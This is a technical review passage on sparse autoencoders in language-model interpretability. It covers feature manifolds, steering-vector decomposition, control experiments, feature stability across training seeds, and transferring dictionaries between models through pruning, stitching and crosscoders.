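Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether an SAE might spend too much of its dictionary on common curves. In their model, concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and the loss on it depends on how many features $n_i$ the SAE uses for it. Training minimises the total

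$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i), \qquad p_i \propto i^{-(1+a)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-b},$$

with a fixed total number of features $N$. The exponent $a$ describes how quickly concepts become rare, and $b$ how quickly extra features reduce the loss on one concept. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $b$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single very common curve, a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts.

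Real SAEs may not behave this way. Michaud and colleagues estimated $b$ at about 0.05 for artificial spheres on which every point was equally far from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a concept can be present to different degrees, adding features stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also found few non-dead features with nearly identical directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which is some evidence against heavy tiling. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's concepts.

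### Seven separate days or a continuous ring

Fitting a circle through the seven points for the days of the week doesn't show that the model uses the space between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, with further checks in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They moved the residual stream around the fitted circle in equal steps after layer 2, at the word for the day, and measured the response at layer 28. The response changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as on an activation plateau. A gain measured at Monday would therefore underestimate the effect of moving most of the way to Tuesday.

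Edits at layer 28 produced a smoother response. That may help explain why earlier work, which steered close to the output, found gradual changes.

Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the space between two days on the ring represents the time of day. Clock times shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

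If these results are right, one feature per day accurately describes how the model represents the week, and the features are not parts of a larger structure. The results don't settle the matter for years, temperatures or colours, which can take intermediate values. For those, there is good evidence in a few models that the activations form a smooth curve, but the idea that later layers compute with the whole curve is still a hypothesis. Running the model on activations at several points between two known values would test it for a particular concept.

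### Decomposing a steering vector

Steering vectors computed as differences of means often work better than single SAE features, so researchers have tried to use SAEs to find out what these vectors contain. Passing a steering vector through the SAE's encoder gives misleading results. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) attributes this to two differences between steering vectors and the activations the SAE was trained on.

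Steering vectors are much shorter. For a vector of zeros, the encoder returns

$$f(0) = \phi\big(b_{\mathrm{enc}} - W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, b_{\mathrm{dec}}\big),$$

which need not be zero. If a steering vector is short enough, its code will be almost the same, whatever its direction. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because real activations also contain components that are present on all text. These cancel when one average is subtracted from another, but the encoder still expects them.

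The usual encoders cannot return negative activations. Suppose the vector $d_F - d_E$ changes English into French, where $d_F$ and $d_E$ are perpendicular, unit-length feature directions for French and English. Without biases, a ReLU encoder returns 1 for French and 0 for English, so the reconstruction adds French but doesn't remove English, and it loses half of the vector's squared length. Encoding the residual stream before and after adding the vector, then subtracting the first code from the second, allows negative differences. But a feature's activation can fall only if it started above zero, so the result depends on the prompt.

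Zhu and colleagues used their AbsTopK SAE, which allows negative activations, to steer two models towards refusing harmful requests, and measured how steering affected their MMLU scores. The table shows the results at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, safety | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Gemma-2-2B, safety | Gemma-2-2B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
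| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| TopK SAE | 78.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 81.3 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| Difference of means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 51.0 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK on every measure, but mostly by small margins. AbsTopK did about as well as the difference of means. Refusal is also an easy case, because the aim was to move in only one direction.

A decomposition can still be useful if it reproduces the vector's effect. In an informal experiment on a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 E4B, a researcher built a difference-of-means vector for neuroticism and rebuilt it from its largest SAE components. For the original vector, the slope of judged neuroticism against steering strength was 1.27 (interval 0.77 to 1.76).

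| Features in the rebuilt vector | Slope |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 2.08 |
| 128 | 1.09 |

Eight features were enough for a clear effect, but the slope didn't rise steadily as the vector became more complete. The 32-feature version steered more strongly than the original vector. The 128-feature version had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the original and a similar slope. The additional features might oppose the trait. The rebuilt vectors might also have had different lengths, because adding up overlapping features counts their shared part more than once. This is one result for one trait in one model, so the order of the three slopes may be partly noise. Steering with the remainder as well, at its original length, would show how much of the effect the chosen features leave out.

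## Testing a dictionary on the model it was built on

To measure how often a dictionary's predictions fail, researchers need to compare predicted and measured effects on prompts not used to build the dictionary. They also need controls, because an edit along a meaningless direction can change the output too.

### The procedure

1. Choose the output, the kind of edit, its size, the layer and the token positions.
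2. Choose the features on one set of prompts, and measure their gains there.
3. Freeze the directions, decoder norms, gains and thresholds, and write down which results would count as a failure.
4. Predict the effect of each edit on a second set of prompts.
5. Run the edits on those prompts, together with the controls.
6. Compare predicted and measured effects, on single prompts as well as on average.

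The output needs a nonzero derivative at the unedited state. A difference between two logits can meet this requirement, but KL divergence from the unedited predictions has zero derivative there, so the first-order prediction would be zero for every edit.

Attribution scores can predict the effects of one kind of edit better than those of another. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared attribution scores with measured effects in Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation was 0.84 for patching, 0.36 for zero-ablation and 0.19 for replacing an activation with its average. The last figure was not clearly different from zero. The reported p-value for zero-ablation implies a sample of about 50 features, compared with 1,000 for patching, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

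The prompts for choosing features should resemble those on which someone will use the edit, but the two sets shouldn't share templates, or the second will be little more than a copy of the first. In Pythia-70M, Sarkar and Deka ranked features by attribution and looked for the 56 features of a published circuit for subject–verb agreement. On prompts from that task, the top 5 per cent of the ranking contained 55 of them. On general text, the ranking recovered only 4 per cent of them. The first result is partly circular, because the published circuit also came from estimated effects, but this doesn't explain the drop.

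The prediction in step 4 can use the frozen gain or a new derivative taken on each test prompt, which is what Guo, Li and Chen used. Comparing both predictions with the measured effect separates the error caused by the change of context from the error caused by curvature. Suppose the example feature, with a decoder norm of 2 and a gain of 0.05, has an activation of 4 on a new prompt. With the frozen gain, the predicted change in output from ablation is $-4 \times 2 \times 0.05 = -0.40$ logits. If the slope on this prompt is only 0.02, the prediction from the new derivative is −0.16. If the measured change is −0.15, the frozen prediction is off by 0.25 logits, of which 0.24 comes from the change of context and 0.01 from curvature.

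### Five measures of agreement

Sign agreement is the share of edits that move the output in the predicted direction. The slope is that of a line fitted to measured effects against predicted effects, and should be 1. Rank correlation compares the order of the predicted and measured effects, and absolute error is the average distance between them. Off-target change is the edit's effect on outputs or prompts that it should not change.

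The following invented example has one set of predictions and three possible sets of measurements, all in logits.

| Feature | Predicted | Half as strong | All lowered by 0.3 | One large miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Correct signs | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
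| Slope | | 0.5 | 1 | −0.23 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the first case, sign agreement and rank correlation are perfect, although every effect is half the predicted size. In the second case, the slope and rank correlation are perfect, although two of the five signs are wrong. This could happen if every edit also did some general damage that lowered the output. In the third case, a single feature makes the slope negative, so a plot of all the effects is worth including.

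Absolute error needs a baseline. In the first case, always predicting zero would also give a mean error of 0.10, so by this measure the dictionary's predictions are no better than assuming that edits do nothing. The error will look small whenever the effects are small.

The off-target change measured depends on which tests are used. An edit that doesn't change the model's answers to unrelated questions may still make it worse at arithmetic or in another language. A weak edit will also do little harm anywhere, so a fair comparison of two directions uses strengths that have the same effect on the target.

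### What each control rules out

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size of the edit | Direction | Any edit of this size would do the same |
| Shuffled decoder | All activations and all directions | The pairing between them | Any direction in the dictionary would work as well |
| Random encoder | Decoder directions | The learned choice of when each feature is active | The activation pattern is irrelevant |
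| SAE trained with a frozen random part | Size of the dictionary and most of the training | Learned directions or learned encoder | A large dictionary scores well by chance |

The random direction should resemble the differences between real activations, as in the tests of activation plateaus. Each feature should also be compared with many random directions, to see whether its effect lies outside the range they produce.

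Shuffling a decoder means giving each feature another feature's decoder vector. The feature's activation still determines when the edit happens, but the shuffle changes the edit's direction. If decoder norms differ, the vectors also need rescaling, or the control will change the edit's length as well.

### Counting features with a causal effect

Sarkar and Deka used several of these controls in a study from May 2026. They wanted to know how many directions at a layer affect the output, and defined a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective rank of

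$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top} J\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the stream. This is expensive to compute, so they counted SAE features instead. Each feature's score was the average absolute value of its activation times the derivative, and a feature counted as causal if its score exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 2 per cent of the features passed in an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They then kept it fixed and replaced parts of the SAE.

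| SAE | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Trained | 328 |
| Random decoder | 225 |
| Shuffled decoder | 170 |
| Random encoder | 3,040 |

The count of 328 is 2 per cent of 16,384, and the same rule would give 328 for any SAE of that size, so it is not a finding. With random decoder directions, the count is 69 per cent of the original, so most of it doesn't depend on the learned directions. The shuffled decoder scored lower than the random one even though it contains all the learned directions, which would be surprising if the count measured how good the directions are.

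The random encoder produced more than nine times as many features above the threshold as the trained encoder. It made 16,367 of the 16,384 features active, so many more features could receive a score, and the higher count doesn't make it a better encoder. Sarkar and Deka conclude that a trained encoder mainly suppresses features. A fairer comparison would restrict the random encoder to the same number of active features per token as the trained one, to show whether the choice of features matters beyond their number.

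They also trained SAEs on an artificial 64-dimensional dataset with 500 features, 50 of which affected the output. In 24 runs, the method recovered none of the 50 directions, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 was enough for a match. Random directions might do better. In 64 dimensions, a random direction exceeds 0.3 with a given target nearly 1 per cent of the time, so even a hundred of them should match some of the 50. This failure may therefore reflect a problem with the test as well as with the SAEs. Either way, the result doesn't support reading the count as a number of recovered directions, and Sarkar and Deka say that the count does not recover a causal basis.

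Their main claim is that larger dictionaries add few causal features. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to about a million features, the number of features in use rose 15.6 times, but the number above the threshold rose only 4.35 times. Before running the analysis, they had specified that the increase in features above the threshold should stay below 10 times for at least four of five thresholds. It did so for only three, reaching 12.3 and 21.4 times at the two loosest, so they reported the test as failed. An appendix describes a similar sweep in which the increase stayed between 4.0 and 4.7 times, even at a quarter of the original threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the main test, where the increase was 12.3 times at three-tenths of the original threshold.

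Feature splitting is also a simpler explanation for the slow growth. The score is an average over all prompts, so if one feature splits into two that are each active half as often, each gets about half the score, and both may fall below the threshold. The results also failed two other criteria set in advance, one for agreement between SAE designs and one for the relationship between a feature's score and how often it is active. The study deserves credit for reporting these failures, because without them and the controls, readers could easily have mistaken 328 for a property of the model.

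### SAEs with frozen random parts

When a control replaces part of a trained SAE, the remaining part is still adapted to the part that was removed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead froze one part at its random starting values and trained the rest. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

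The table shows results with about 160 active features per token. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which here tests whether transferring feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" changes the country the model names without changing other facts, such as the language. The frozen decoder's editing scores cover several sparsity levels.

| Version | Explained variance, JumpReLU | Editing score, BatchTopK |
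|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Features were about as easy to describe in the soft-frozen version (0.88) as in the trained one (0.90). In one setting, when a classifier was limited to one feature for detecting a concept, the fully frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70.

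Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This seems right for describing features and detecting concepts, because a dictionary of 73,728 random directions will contain some that happen to correlate with any common topic. The case is weaker for editing, because the close match comes from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction lets each vector turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was initially perpendicular to it.

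The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they did clearly worse. The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder achieved only about a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement. Even that much may be due to the test itself, which trains a mask to select the features to transfer. With enough directions to choose from, the mask can assemble a useful edit even if no single direction is useful. The editing score is therefore weak evidence of whether an individual dictionary entry is reliable.

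No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared by October 2026. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of current evaluations and not of SAEs in general.

As a further control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, reports that the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature's clear description may therefore come from patterns in the text rather than from anything the model has learned to compute.

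### Stability across training seeds

Another test is to retrain an SAE from a different random seed and see which features return. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs of about 131,000 features on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. They recommend treating an SAE as one useful decomposition of the activations, not as a list of the features a model truly uses.

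The share of features that reappear in another run depends on what counts as the same feature and on how long the SAE was trained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another run if one of that run's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

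Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also found more stability when they compared SAEs of increasing size on embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to about 131,000. They argue that larger dictionaries recover more and more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that SAEs recovered almost only the common features in an artificial dataset with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies. Three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and TopK recovered 43 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Rare features therefore most need checking.

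Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. A feature's neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the ten closest ones in the same SAE. They had expected isolated features to be more stable, since nothing nearby could take their place, but found that crowded features were more stable. In Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82 per cent of the time. Combining six statistics, including crowding, identified the stable feature in such pairs 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone.

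A crowded feature could match a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while the second-best match showed almost no correlation. Randomly rotating the other dictionary also reduced the prediction to chance. This is good evidence that crowding predicts real recurrence, at least for TopK SAEs.

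They didn't test edits, though, and crowding may make editing harder. An edit along a crowded direction also changes the readings along nearby directions, so a feature could appear in every run and still be hard to edit without side effects.

### Stable directions with unstable activations

Two training runs can also produce nearly the same directions but different activations, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They call an SAE identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations, apart from their order and sign.

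For example, a dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and up to two active features, can represent the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ either as the third direction or as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If one SAE encodes the vector as the third feature alone and another encodes it as the sum, ablating the first feature changes nothing in the former and removes $(0.6, 0)$ in the latter. Steering along the first direction adds the same vector in both. Unstable activations therefore affect ablation and clamping but not steering.

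The ambiguity disappears if features that occur in the data together are close to perpendicular. In the version that Nelson and colleagues use, the reconstruction $Dz$ must have nearly the same length as the list of activations $z$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 ,$$

for all activations on any set of features that two observed inputs use between them. The matrix $D$ contains the decoder vectors, and a small $\delta$ means little ambiguity. They also allow negative activations, as in AbsTopK, and report that their modified SAEs are more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs and reconstruct the data better.

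### Massive activations and the most important features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in several models, the features with the largest effects are less stable across runs than other features. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose ablation raised the loss most had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9 per cent of the stream's variance along one direction. Many combinations of features can reproduce that direction, and each run produces a different one. Ablating one of these features adds a component that was never in the stream, as with $d_+$ in the earlier example. In four models, removing only the part outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as a full ablation, so these features rank highly mostly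 because ablating them adds that component.

Adding an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAE raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction. For an existing SAE, one can instead leave the affected features out of the ranking, which excludes less than 4 per cent of the features in use. When this was done, between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B didn't have the problem, which is reassuring because much of the evidence on SAE edits comes from them. Across whole dictionaries, the share of recurring features stayed between 44 and 68 per cent even with the dominant direction removed, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

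The paper shows the practical downside with an editing test. It selected five of the top 50 features and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded if it switched the preference when the subject changed but not when another noun changed.

| Model | Original ranking | Affected features excluded | Dominant direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
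| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 64 to 65 per cent whichever method was used. The corrected rankings are clearly better in the affected models, but in two of them the edits still failed more than 90 per cent of the time, so stability alone is not enough for edits to succeed.

### Whether an unstable feature can support an edit

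A dictionary entry can, in principle, be useful for steering even if another SAE would not contain it. Steering adds a fixed vector to a fixed model, so the result doesn't depend on other SAEs. If the frozen entry predicts the effect of steering on unseen prompts and beats the controls, it is usable on that model. Instability across SAEs is a more serious objection to the claim that the model itself uses the feature.

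Results from SAEs trained on less data are consistent with this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small budgets with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet SAEs at every budget scored close to the reference on a test of whether ablating the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. More data didn't consistently improve scores on RAVEL. But these tests involve editing sets of features chosen with labelled examples, so they show that different dictionaries can support similar edits, not that any particular unstable feature is reliable.

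Most unstable features may also be too weak to be worth editing. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, partly to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable ones still raised the loss much less. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A feature could still matter for one particular output while barely affecting the loss on general text.

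Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, and suggest that each run yields different directions within the same region. However, the effective rank of these subspaces was about 60 per cent of the stream's dimension. Even a random direction would have more than half of its squared length in a subspace that large, so the overlap does little to help recover a particular edit from a new SAE. Retraining the SAE may not produce an unstable feature again, so anyone who relies on one should save its vector, along with the encoder weights and threshold if the edit is an ablation.

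## Testing a dictionary on other models

A dictionary can predict the effects of edits well on its development model, where researchers chose its directions, gains and thresholds, and still be useless on any other model. The claim that a dictionary "works on another model" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What stays the same | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same vectors work | The directions, perhaps after a fixed conversion | Edit the new model along them and compare the effects with the frozen predictions and with controls |
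| The same recipe works | The procedure and its settings | Build a new dictionary and repeat the tests on unseen prompts |
| The same finding recurs | A statement about how the model computes something | Run an experiment whose result would differ if the model computed it another way |

Claims about what transfers between models are largely independent of one another. A 768-entry vector from GPT-2-Small cannot be added to Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-entry residual stream, but the same training procedure runs on both models. A dictionary retrained on a new model may also steer it reliably even if that model solves the task differently.

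Researchers can carry a dictionary entry over to another model in four ways: reuse it in a modified copy of the original model, map its vector into another model's residual stream, train one dictionary on both models, or rebuild the dictionary from scratch.

### Direct reuse in a modified copy

A dictionary's vectors can be used without conversion on a fine-tuned or pruned copy of the original model, because the copy's residual stream has the same width. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Another method, Wanda, chooses weights based on both their absolute values and the usual size of their inputs.

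In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, published in March 2026, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó applied SAEs trained on the original Gemma models to pruned copies. The table shows the results when pruning removed half the weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 64 corresponds to the uncertainty of a random choice among 64 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Variance unexplained | Active features per token | Perplexity |
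|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma-2-2B, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs. The reconstruction results for Gemma 3 1B support this, but the pruned model's perplexity is so high that it can hardly predict text, so there is little left to steer. Gemma-2-2B kept much more of its ability to predict text after the same pruning, although its SAE left fifteen times as much variance unexplained.

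The low figures for Gemma 3 may also make the SAE look better than it is, because a few very large entries probably account for most of the variance in the unscaled stream. When the researchers rescaled every entry to equal variance and trained their own SAEs on the result, 37 per cent of the variance remained unexplained, even with 64 active features.

They also ablated single features, using SAEs trained separately on the original and pruned models. After 30 per cent Wanda pruning, the average KL divergence from the unedited output fell from 0.695 to 0.268 in Gemma 3 1B but rose from 0.497 to 0.565 in Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts may not reflect changes in the features' effects, because the procedure also deleted the reconstruction error. In the original Gemma 3, the 100 features that best matched a feature in the other model's SAE gave a divergence of 0.695, and the 100 worst gave 0.696.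 This suggests that most of the divergence came from the deleted error. If so, the experiment can't show whether any feature's effect survived pruning.

Reconstruction can't show this either. It compares $x$ with $\hat x$ at the edited layer, while the gain depends on the later layers, which pruning changes too. Suppose three features had these gains in the original model and in a pruned copy (the numbers are invented):

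| Feature | Predicted gain | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The predicted signs and ranking of the edits' effects are all correct, but every effect is half the predicted size. The SAE could still reconstruct both models' residual streams equally well.

Something similar can happen within a single model when only the prompt format changes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests a steering direction built from multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A, B and C. The direction, layer, position and strength stayed fixed while only the labels changed. In all four models, the part of the edit that acts on the output had less effect with X, Y and Z, and less still with 1, 2 and 3, but always more than the rest of the edit.

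### A linear map between two streams

Models of different widths need a conversion. Model stitching fits one by running the same text through models A and B and learning a linear map with an offset in each direction:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = M_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow \approx h_B, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow \approx h_A .$$

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train both maps together. Their loss adds a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, if a round trip doesn't return to its starting point:

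$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\Big(\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\rVert^2\Big).$$

A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between two states, so the offset cancels and the vector becomes $M_\uparrow\delta$. A probe or an encoder vector $w$ needs a different rule. It has to give the same score in B as it gave in A, and since

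$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot(M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) = (M_\downarrow^{\top} w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant},$$

its counterpart in B is $M_\downarrow^{\top} w$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) calls these the steering law and the probe law. If B stores the first coordinate of A at twice the size and the second unchanged, the steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 1)$, but the probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$. The two laws agree only when the map is a pure rotation, possibly with a reflection.

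Whether the gain carries over depends on what the later layers of B do. If the stitched model gave the same output as A for every state, so that $y_B(T_\uparrow(h)) = y_A(h)$, the chain rule would give

$$\nabla y_A\cdot\delta = \nabla y_B\cdot M_\uparrow\delta ,$$

and the same edit would have the same effect. But the training loss compares only activations. To see how much the outputs differ, Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of a small model, mapped the result, and finished in the larger model. The table gives the cross-entropy, where lower is better.

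| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2-Small and GPT-2-Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen and colleagues say the weaker model limits the combination, which fits the result for the GPT-2 pair. In the other two pairs, the combination was clearly worse than either model alone, so the map lost something the larger model needs.

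They also moved whole SAEs, multiplying each decoder direction by $M_\uparrow$ and sending B's stream through $T_\downarrow$ before the encoder. The transferred SAE was better than random but worse than one trained on the larger model. One reason is that its decoder directions all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's stream. It was still a good starting point for further training, which reached around 90 per cent explained variance in Pythia-160M with 30 to 50 per cent less computation.

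The intervention test used steering vectors that change the language of a response. Chen and colleagues built them in Gemma-2-2B from 100 pairs of sentences per language, mapped them to Gemma-2-9B, and compared them with vectors built directly in the larger model. The mapped vectors worked about as well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. An average over languages would therefore describe hardly any of them, and success with French would be little reason to trust the mapped vector for another language.

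A good test also needs concepts that were not used to fit the map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between two models' Jacobian-lens vectors on one set of concepts and tests it on others that share no word stem with them. It compares each rotated vector with the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector from a map fitted to shuffled pairs. The shuffled map is a control that shows how well a map of the same form does when the paired concepts don't correspond.

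### One dictionary trained on several models

A crosscoder learns features for two or more models at once. Each feature has a single activation, computed from all the models' streams, and a separate decoder direction for each model $m$:

$$f = \phi\Big(\sum_m W_{\mathrm{enc}}^m x^m + b\Big), \qquad \hat x^m = b^m + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m .$$

A standard loss adds up the reconstruction errors and penalises activations in proportion to the total length of their decoder vectors:

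$$\sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat x^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m\rVert .$$

The pair $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ works as a translation. To carry a steering vector $v^A$ over, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) selects the $k$ shared features whose directions in A are most similar to it and averages their directions in B, weighted by that similarity:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} c_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i\in S} c_i}, \qquad c_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

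The formula loses any part of $v^A$ that the shared features don't cover. It also scores each feature separately, so several similar features can dominate the average. It doesn't preserve the length of the edit, so the strength has to be recalibrated in B.

The activation $f_i$ in a crosscoder depends on both models, which makes it inconvenient to ablate a feature in only one of them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Half of the training steps use all four models to select which features to keep, and the other half use a single model chosen at random.

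| Dictionary | Average variance explained | Average KL divergence after replacing the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE, one model at a time | 0.803 | 0.330 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.869 |

The shared dictionary loses little reconstruction accuracy, and its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new model by training only its encoder, decoder and biases against the existing features. The list of features and their descriptions then carry over, but the decoder directions are new, so the gains have to be measured again. Correlated activations are evidence that a feature responds to the same text in both models, but even within one model, the text a feature responds to is a weak guide to its effect.

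### The Jacobian lens on other models

Rebuilding a dictionary from scratch on another model tests the method used to make it, and such attempts are unusually well documented for the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues ran most experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When they told a model to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens readings more often in larger models. These replications come from one team and one family of models, so they don't show how well the lens works elsewhere.

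Within days of the release, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool, offered lenses for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, which shows that the recipe is easy to run. To test whether it works, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two collaborators repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts and leaving out the first four tokens of each, where the stream vectors were unusually long. Nanda reports the results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic had invited him to write.

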